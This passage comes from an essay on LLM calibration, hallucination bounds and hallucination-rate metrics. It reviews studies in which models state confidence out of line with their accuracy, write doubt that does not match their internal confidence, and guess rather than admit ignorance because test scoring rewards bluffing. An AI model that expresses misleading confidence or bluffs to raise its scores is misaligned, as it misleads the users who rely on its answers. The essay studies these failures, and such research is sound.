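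This brings back the kind of measure Dunn rejected, but Beddor suggests requiring only the best score the believer can achieve on the topic. The cardinal process would probably meet that standard too, since no other level of confidence would score better when the believer sees a red patch. Tang had already criticised allowances of this kind. If someone can't follow a simple logical argument, the best credence they can manage may still be a bad one, and it seems wrong to call it perfectly justified.

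### Why calibration and knowledge come apart

Suppose a model answers every yes-or-no question at random and gives each answer 50% confidence. If half of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated. None of the right answers is knowledge, because the model could just as easily have given the opposite answer and had no evidence for either.

Calibrated answers can fall short of knowledge even at high confidence, so the problem isn't just that someone who is 50% confident in an answer doesn't believe it. If all ten million ticket holders in a lottery with one winner are 99.99999% confident that their tickets lost, they are perfectly calibrated as a group. Yet most epistemologists would say that none of them knows their ticket lost. This suggests that knowledge requires more than the accurate odds that calibration guarantees.

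A calibrated model's confidence can also fail to distinguish knowledge from guesswork. The model described earlier scores 90% on true-or-false questions by retaining 80% of the answers and guessing the rest. If it gives every answer 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but 90% is too low for the answers it has retained and much too high for its guesses.

Developers can calibrate a model without changing its answers. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the number that works best on a separate set of questions. This changes the probabilities but not which option is most probable, so an answer that was a lucky guess before the adjustment is still one afterwards.

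It also seems possible to have knowledge without being calibrated. Imagine a student who is 95% confident in each of 200 dates and gets them all right. She is underconfident by five points. To be perfectly calibrated at that confidence, she would have to get ten of the dates wrong, and it would be absurd to require those mistakes for her to know the other dates. Being overconfident about composers' birthdays also doesn't stop her from knowing Einstein's, although both would count towards her ECE.

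Larger understatements are harder to judge. Someone who is only 60% confident may not believe the answer at all, in which case most theories would deny that they know it. But stated confidence may not match what the speaker believes. A modest expert may say "60%" and then stake a year's salary on the answer. If a model states 60% for Einstein's birthday but gives the same date in every sample and relies on it in later calculations, a functional account could still attribute the belief to it. On Tang's theory, a credence of 60% would be unjustified here, since the grounds support a much higher one. The outright belief that Einstein was born on 14 March could still be justified, because it only needs grounds that make it very likely. Whether understated confidence rules out knowledge therefore depends on whether knowing requires the right degree of confidence or only a justified belief.

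### Choosing which answers to believe

Good calibration is still useful because it lets people select a group of answers and know what share of them is correct. If a model is perfectly calibrated, at least 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence or more will be correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they kept only the answers with a P(True) above 50%.

How much a user gains also depends on discrimination. Suppose a second model, like the one in the worked example, gets 76 out of 100 right. It gives 96% confidence to 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 56% to the other 50, of which 28 are right. This second model is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is about 0.77. A user who believes only the high-confidence answers gets 48 true beliefs from either model, but gets 12 false beliefs from the first and only two from the second.

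Pettigrew's paper contains a formula that can help to decide how much confidence to require. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false one costs W, and having no belief is worth nothing. If W is greater than R, believing is better than suspending judgement when the probability of being right is above

W ÷ (R + W)

If a false belief is five times as bad as a true one is good, the threshold for believing an answer is about 83%. A user who applied it to the first model would accept the 60 answers with 90% confidence, expecting 54 to be right. Only 48 would be right and 12 would be wrong, for a total of 48 − (5 × 12) = −12, so the user would have done better to believe none of them. If the model had given their actual accuracy of 80% as its confidence, the user would have rejected them. But even accurate confidence figures are averages, so a model that is well calibrated overall can be badly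 overconfident about a particular subject.

Calibration doesn't help a user who sees only the answer "9 May". The model may have given that date a probability of 56%, but a user who never sees the figure, or ignores it, will believe all 100 answers and be right 76% of the time. Their way of forming beliefs is then no more reliable than the model's overall accuracy, however well calibrated the model is. Michael and colleagues argue that users need to be able to rely on the confidence a model states, and Hu and colleagues want systems to communicate confidence to the people who make decisions.

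A developer could also apply the threshold for users by having the system decline to answer when its confidence is too low. Users would then benefit without seeing a number, but the developer would have chosen one level of caution for everyone, whatever was at stake for them.

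## How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a large collection of multiple-choice tasks. When the options were lettered and the model could see them all, larger models were better calibrated, and the largest models' probabilities came close to the share of answers they got right. A few solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

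Most of those models had only been pretrained. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's training after pretraining made its calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues had also found worse calibration in models trained on human feedback, though adjusting the temperature largely corrected it.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation for why pretrained models can be well calibrated and lose this after preference training. Pretraining penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If texts complete a sentence with "March" seven times in ten, the model does best by giving "March" 70%. Training on people's preferences doesn't reward matching these frequencies, because it raises the probability of the preferred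 answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The paper compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, grouping answers by meaning. The pretrained version and a version also trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, but the model was badly miscalibrated after preference training.

Written reasoning can also make a model poorly calibrated. According to the paper, a model is calibrated only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This is feasible when the answer is a birthday, but not when it is the result of a long calculation.

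### Eleven models on six tests

Many recent studies rely on the confidence that models state. Michael and colleagues measured it for 11 models on six sets of questions. They published their plans before doing the analysis (preregistration), so they couldn't quietly choose the most striking result afterwards. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right.

That nine-point gap conceals large differences between the tests. Averaging the 11 models' results on each one gives these figures:

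| Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 82% | 94% |
| Science questions | 91% | 96% |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| Life expectancy | 61% | 53% |
| Judging ready-made answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% |

For the ready-made answers, "accuracy" is the share that were true. The models were underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident on the rest. A study with more science questions and fewer logic puzzles could have found that models are underconfident overall.

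People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known this since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence responds less than accuracy to how hard a question is. Some models' confidence responded very little on the logic puzzles. Four models solved at least 95% of them, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. OpenAI's o3 solved 97% and stated 82% confidence, while GPT-4o solved only 36% and stated 86%.

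Researchers studying this effect may partly be selecting for errors if they call a test hard because models did badly on it. In an extreme case, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, rejected any that leading models answered correctly, and then reported calibration errors above 80% for the models of the time. If a model had been confident and right about a question, that answer could not count in its favor because the question was no longer in the test.

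### A test with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues therefore designed LifeEval, a test whose difficulty doesn't depend on how well models do. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model predicts the person's age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a man who has reached 25, for example, it might predict 78 and give a 35% probability that this is within five years of the truth.

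Official life tables make it possible to calculate the real chance. Let qᵢ be the probability that someone of that sex who reaches age i dies at that age. If the person has reached age a, the chance of surviving to age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

A guess of k with a margin of r years is then right with probability

Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

With these questions, unlike ordinary ones, a single answer can show that a model is miscalibrated. If the model states 35% and the real chance is 20%, its confidence is 15 points too high, regardless of when the person dies.

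Ten of the 11 models guessed ages almost as well as possible, scoring between 53% and 55%, when the best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average. They were much worse at judging how good their guesses were. When the guess had to be within a year, they stated 34% confidence on average, but the real chance of being right was under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the real chance was 92%.

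The five models marketed as reasoning models were far better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. The overconfidence of Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, rose by almost one point for every point of added difficulty, as it would if the model stated the same confidence every time.

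Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong signs in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in only one of 751 responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model whose ECE was also low, at 0.040. Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole advantage. An evidentialist wouldn't object to memorisation, since a life table is the evidence that should settle how confident to be. But memorisation does make the result a poor guide to questions for which no such table exists.

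The advantage was also much smaller on some other tests. On the science questions, reasoning and chat models had about the same average ECE, and o3 was underconfident by 15 points.

### Newer models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but one person isn't a representative sample.

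Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so these rankings don't measure calibration alone. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but didn't improve further at the highest (0.121).

One of the unknowable questions was about the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. High-performing models usually stated 25% confidence on such questions, which is correct for a model with no information choosing among four options, but they were right far more than a quarter of the time. Perhaps the right option was often the most plausible of the four. If so, the models had some evidence for their answers that their stated confidence did not reflect.

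In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were right, whether the test presented the evidence cleanly or buried it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

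*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match three answers to their authors. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 64% and it was right 63% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's average confidence was 67% and it was right 94% of the time, which made it 27 points underconfident. On another test, GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 points overconfident and Claude Fable 5 was nearly calibrated. It makes little sense to call either model well or badly calibrated without naming the task.

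How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends partly on the difficulty of the task. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) measured 12 models on standard and hard tasks. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 20 points on the standard tasks and 42 on the hard ones. Even the best calibrated, a Claude model, was 2.5 points underconfident on the standard tasks and almost 20 points overconfident on the hard ones.

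In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one in one or two sessions. The researchers removed problems that had already been solved or had no clear answer, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine in nearly three weeks.

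The model produced nine new theorems and counterexamples, all formalised in Lean, which is impressive, but its forecasts were very poor. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. Letting the model choose its own problems doesn't excuse this. It gave the problems it chose an average chance of 62%, so if its forecasts had been calibrated, about 62% of them would have worked out, even though it picked them for their high forecasts. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible simplification of a problem for a complete proof.

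The forecasts were still useful for choosing where to start. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a forecast of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had a 71% chance of having the higher forecast.

### Whether a reasoning model's doubts are real

Reasoning models often write things like "wait" or "I'm not sure" before they answer. A reader may take such phrases as signs of real uncertainty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, checked this by dividing the written reasoning into steps. For each step they had another model score how decisive the wording sounded, D, and compared it with a measure of the model's internal confidence, C:

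faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

Accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. A model that sounds certain and is certain gets a perfect score even if it is wrong.

They measured C in three ways. The first used the probabilities of the tokens in the step. The second combined token probabilities with the model's internal activity, so that doubt about an early step could carry over to later ones. For the third, they had the model continue ten times from the beginning of the step and counted how many continuations agreed with the original.

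In the main experiments, faithfulness averaged between about 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the model and the measure, so the wording was typically off by between a fifth and a third of the scale. The decisiveness of the wording also depended only weakly on difficulty. QwQ-32B correctly answered 87% of competition mathematics problems and 11% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but its decisiveness fell only from 0.75 to 0.55.

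Training a model to reason can widen the gap between the confidence it expresses and its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one trained on two million examples of another model's reasoning. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness dropped from 0.80 to 0.46, while internal confidence, on the measure based on internal activity, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The model had apparently learned to write as if it had doubts. Prompting models to express their uncertainty accurately barely changed average faithfulness.

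But the three measures of internal confidence often disagreed. How decisive a whole piece of reasoning sounded correlated at 0.63 with the measure based on token probabilities and only 0.10 with the one based on repetition. Gani and colleagues suggest that these models may have no single internal uncertainty for their words to express. If they are right, anyone who claims that a model sounds surer than it is would need to specify which measure of confidence they are using. The models in this study were mostly small, so newer and larger ones may behave differently.

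### What a model learns when it learns to predict its own accuracy

Developers can train a model to predict whether it will be right instead of relying on its wording. Kadavath and colleagues did this to obtain P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. After training on trivia questions, their model could often predict which arithmetic and programming questions it would get right, but its probabilities for them were poorly calibrated. It also predicted its own success somewhat better than that of a similar model with different training, so it had learned more than which questions are hard in general.

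Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, examined what such training teaches. They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the confidence the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that the training had left out. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because the trained models gave their confidence through an added component that reads internal activity, and the untrained ones had to write a number.)

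Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with two properties of each question. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

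Suppose a question about a composer's birthday has four options, and the model gives a 97% probability to 9 May and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whichever date is correct, but its accuracy on the question is 97% if the composer was born on 9 May and 1% if the composer was born on one of the other dates.

On questions similar to the training questions, the trained confidence followed accuracy. For one model trained and tested on arithmetic, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.99. On less familiar questions, confidence followed consistency instead. When the same model was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even though it got many questions wrong almost every time by choosing the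 same wrong option. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when they were tested on science or medicine.

This leaves consistent errors undetected because, outside familiar subjects, the model's trained confidence is as high for consistently wrong answers as for consistently right ones. To tell them apart, the model needs outside information, such as how often it has been wrong about minor composers, which it can get only from questions whose answers someone has checked. Yax and colleagues compare this to how an outside observer learns what a model is good at by watching it.

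Their finding also suggests that the probes Tan and colleagues used to catch self-consistent errors may do much worse on unfamiliar questions. Those probes worked well after training on questions similar to the ones they were tested on.

The same may be true of people. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's confidence about what they saw tracked how consistently they gave an answer more closely than whether it was right. The experiments on models used small systems that answered without reasoning, so they don't establish how well the largest models can predict their errors, although the basic difficulty of telling a consistent answer from a correct one doesn't depend on size.

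### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better confidence in its final answer. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding a model only for right answers makes its calibration worse. A method called RLCR, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, describe and build on, adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

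reward = z − (c − z)²

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.27 if it states 90%. Whatever the model's chance of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states exactly that chance.

RLCR worked on familiar kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a small open model that was overconfident about both mathematics and facts, and trained it with RLCR on mathematics problems. Its calibration became good on another mathematics test but remained very poor on a test of factual questions, where its ECE was 0.730, compared with 0.873 without any calibration training.

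Zhang and colleagues' method, TTCL, continues training the model on the new questions without needing the correct answers. The model answers each question several times. TTCL treats the most common answer as correct and uses the share of responses that agree with an answer as the target for the model's confidence in it. On the factual questions, TTCL reduced the ECE of the RLCR-trained model from 0.730 to 0.290. Across eight tests and three models that had not had calibration training, it reduced ECE by an average of 71%.

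Much of the improvement came from lower stated confidence. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B was right only 2.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.906. With TTCL, its accuracy was still only 3.5%, but the ECE fell to 0.352, so users would have had more warning that an answer might be wrong.

TTCL also has the weakness that Yax and colleagues found, because agreement among a model's answers is a form of consistency. Zhang and colleagues prove that their training objective differs from the ideal one by at most 2ε, where ε is the average gap between an answer's share of agreement and its real chance of being right. This bound is small when agreement is a good guide to truth. But if the model repeats an error every time, the gap for that answer is close to 1, and TTCL will train the model to be nearly certain of the error.

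The method could even create such errors, because rewarding the most common answer makes it more common, which raises the target confidence. The model could end up always giving one wrong answer with 100% confidence. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by basing the targets partly on answers from earlier rounds of training, which slows the feedback but doesn't give the model any new information about what is true.

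### What users infer from an answer

Most users can judge an answer only by its wording. In experiments by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 people in the United States read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most lacked the expertise to judge the answers independently, and they couldn't see the model's own probabilities.

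The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. For the three models, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was between 75% and 78%, where 50% would be guessing. For the participants' estimates, it was only 59% or 60%. The participants were also too confident in the models on multiple-choice questions. The explanations sounded much the same whether the model's probability was high or low, so the participants had little information about how confident the model was.

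In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People responded sensibly to these phrases. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers, but their own answers didn't become more accurate. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. Someone in that position would do best to suspend judgement or look the answer up, which the experiment didn't allow.

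The models in these experiments are old, but the participants' preference for long explanations may well persist among users today. Reasoning models can produce a great deal of text for each answer, so this preference has more opportunity to affect how people judge their answers.

### Reliability, safety or neither

Believing a model's high-confidence answers is itself a process with a truth ratio, so results that compare confidence with accuracy bear on reliability. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the test with buried evidence, that ratio was about 81%. The model's stated confidence of 98% would mislead a user about the ratio but doesn't lower it. The hard-easy effect makes "high-confidence answers" too broad a type of process, because the same stated confidence can go with a high truth ratio on science questions and a low one on logic puzzles. Dunn's version of reliabilism judges a process by the calibration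 of its degrees of belief. By that standard, the reasoning models' beliefs about life expectancy in LifeEval were much better justified than the chat models'. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues concern the reliability of users. People who can barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones will end up with beliefs about as accurate as its answers overall.

None of these averages shows whether a particular true answer could easily have been false. The work of Yax and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because a confidence signal that tracks consistency indicates how likely the model is to give a different answer on another draw. A low value is a reason to think that even a right answer was unsafe, while a high value rules out only the risk that another draw would have given a different answer. TTCL can make right answers safer in this limited sense by making them more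 consistent, but it also makes some wrong answers more consistent.

Other results don't bear on either condition. Gani and colleagues found that a model's words don't match its internal confidence. That finding concerns how openly the model communicates, and an answer can be reliable and safe even if the text before it sounds hesitant. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident about who wrote which answer, but this didn't make it less accurate. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident about the 78 conjectures it failed to settle, but this is no reason to doubt its results on the nine it settled, because whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how likely the model thought it was to find one.

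## Why models guess, and how often their guesses are wrong

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday when it could have replied "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces models that guess, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

A model can't reliably state someone's birthday unless it can distinguish the correct date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues use this idea to derive a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate.

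Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and assume that the training texts contain only valid statements. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

Now imagine a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn as often as people write them, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. We can use the model itself as the judge by accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of items misjudged in this way ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). Then

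err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E|, the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, is tiny for birthdays. The term δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the total probability those statements have in the training texts.

The proof covers the two mistakes the judge can make. If it accepts many errors, the model must write errors often, because each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects many valid statements, much of what people write falls below the threshold, so much of what the model writes does too, unless δ is large. Valid statements below the threshold make up only a small share of the model's output, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

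Suppose the texts mention the birthdays of 1,000 obscure people equally often, and a model has learned their names but nothing about the dates. It spreads its probability evenly over 365,000 possible statements, of which 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors. Each gets 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies all the valid statements and none of the errors, which makes err_iiv one half. Since the judge accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1,000/364,000, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

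Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ isn't zero, the model would score better on the training objective if the probabilities of all the accepted statements were multiplied by one suitable number and the rest were rescaled to match. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will usually learn to.

### Why "I don't know" escapes the bound

The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. In the example, such a model would give all its probability to a reply that never appears in the training texts, so δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could use a calculator and a database of questions and answers to build a system that never hallucinates, as long as it declined to answer anything else.

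The quantity δ compares what a model writes with what people write. It does not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, though they treat it as a measure of miscalibration. A model that declines to answer most questions can have a large δ and still be right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

### Facts that appear only once

A pretrained model must guess more often when its training texts leave out more facts. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such quantities. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she caught only once. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she hasn't caught yet is roughly 20%.

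In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala applied this idea to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the result to questions from users and to "I don't know" replies. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

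err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is about 18% minus δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound tells us nothing.

The model may have memorised every fact it saw once. Those facts only help to estimate how often people will ask about facts it never saw. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so for facts of this kind the bound can't be much higher.

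The theory predicts errors about facts that rarely or never appear in the training texts, so it gives a reason to judge answers about Einstein separately from answers about Kalai.

### What the theory assumes

Some of the assumptions make the bound lower than the error rate to expect in practice. Real training texts contain mistakes, people can write the same fact in several ways, and users' questions differ from those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors under these conditions. They also count an answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

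The assumption that facts have no pattern matters more. In its simplest form, Kalai and Vempala's argument assumes that, after training, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true. This is nearly right for birthdays but not for birth years, since a chemist who published in 1950 wasn't born in 1949. *Innovation* (2026), which restates their results and derives further bounds, describes a relaxed version in which a statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average. It also notes that one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training collection grows, until it rules nothing out. They avoid this only by making another assumption, about how probable the different facts are.

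Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the theory on small models in 2025. As predicted, hallucination rose with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then deliberately made a model less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. This fits the formula, since a larger δ allows fewer errors. It also shows that developers need not accept a calibrated model's error rate.

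Some errors come from a model's design rather than from missing facts. In the 1980s, many language models predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "out of", because the word that settles it, "she" or "he", comes much earlier in the sentence. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must get at least half of these cases wrong, however much text it is trained on.

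The bound matters mainly for models that have only been pretrained. Later training often makes models less calibrated, as it did with GPT-4, and it can teach them to decline to answer. If a chatbot still invents birthdays after that training, those errors need another explanation.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score, even for Kalai's birthday, where p may be only 1/365. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in an exam. A model that guessed whenever it was unsure would outscore an otherwise identical one that admitted its doubts.

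"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to choose a threshold t and take away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

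p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. A random guess at Kalai's birthday would lose almost three points.

Many exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust its caution. If the threshold is hidden, the testers' choice can determine whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher. Kalai and colleagues also want to add penalties to the main tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still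 rewarded guessing.

The arithmetic shows that guessing raises scores, but not that scoring causes models to guess. Showing that would require knowing how much developers train models to do well on these tests, or training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. The proposal could also be unpopular. Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users accustomed to confident answers would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. That might be true of casual users, but a lawyer checking a citation has good reason to prefer no answer to a guess.

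### A default that familiar names switch off

Scoring explains why developers might end up with models that guess, but not what happens inside a model when it guesses. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To see how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, processed particular questions, they traced its "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas.

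They found that declining to answer was the model's default. A group of "can't answer" features was active whenever a user asked a question, unless other features suppressed it. When the user asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". When the user asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, nothing suppressed them, and the model declined.

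Lindsey and colleagues then switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, and the model fairly consistently claimed that he played chess. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed the default even though it couldn't recall any specific paper.

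Being familiar with a person is weak evidence of knowing a particular fact about them. Kalai's name appears on many papers, but few texts give his birthday, so a model like the one Anthropic studied might guess when asked for it. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek-V3 works the same way, though, and the Anthropic study examined only a small number of questions in one model.

If a model declines to answer by default like this, some of its refusals are evidence that it lacks information. It declined to answer about Batkin because it had no information, which is what an evidentialist would want. But an answer shows only that something suppressed the default, which could have been a fact the model retained or a name it recognized.

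### What a hallucination rate is divided by

To measure how often models guess wrongly, testers have to record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. OpenAI's SimpleQA did this in 2024 with 4,326 short factual questions. In its 2025 article on hallucination, OpenAI compared two of its own models on that test:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
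| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of all questions, 54% of those it attempted (26 ÷ 48), and 33% of those it didn't get right (26 ÷ 78). People have called each of these percentages a hallucination rate.

The best-known current test uses the last of them. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the rate as

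hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so right answers are left out. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting has the lowest rate of any model, 4% when rounded to the nearest percent.

Suppose a model gets 450 of 1,000 questions right and has a rate of 4.2%, which would round to Carbon's figure. It got 4.2% of the other 550 wrong, or about 23. If none of its answers were partly right, it attempted 473 questions and got 4.9% of them wrong. Suppose another model gets 600 right and has a rate of 50%. It gave 200 wrong answers out of 800, so 25% of its answers were wrong, although the rate might suggest that half were.

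In general, if a is the share of all questions a model gets right and h is its hallucination rate, then

error among answers = h(1 − a) ÷ (a + h(1 − a))

This figure bears on process reliability because subtracting it from one gives the truth ratio of the answers the model attempts. The two models in the example have truth ratios of about 95% and 75%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee a high truth ratio. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 8%. If such a model got 5% of the questions right, an 8% rate would mean that it got 7.6% wrong (8% of the other 95%), so most of the answers it gave would be false.

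*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* misstates the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It gives one model 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which can't both be correct under that definition because they add up to more than 100%. Under Artificial Analysis' own definition, the model was wrong on about 40% of the questions.

### The latest results

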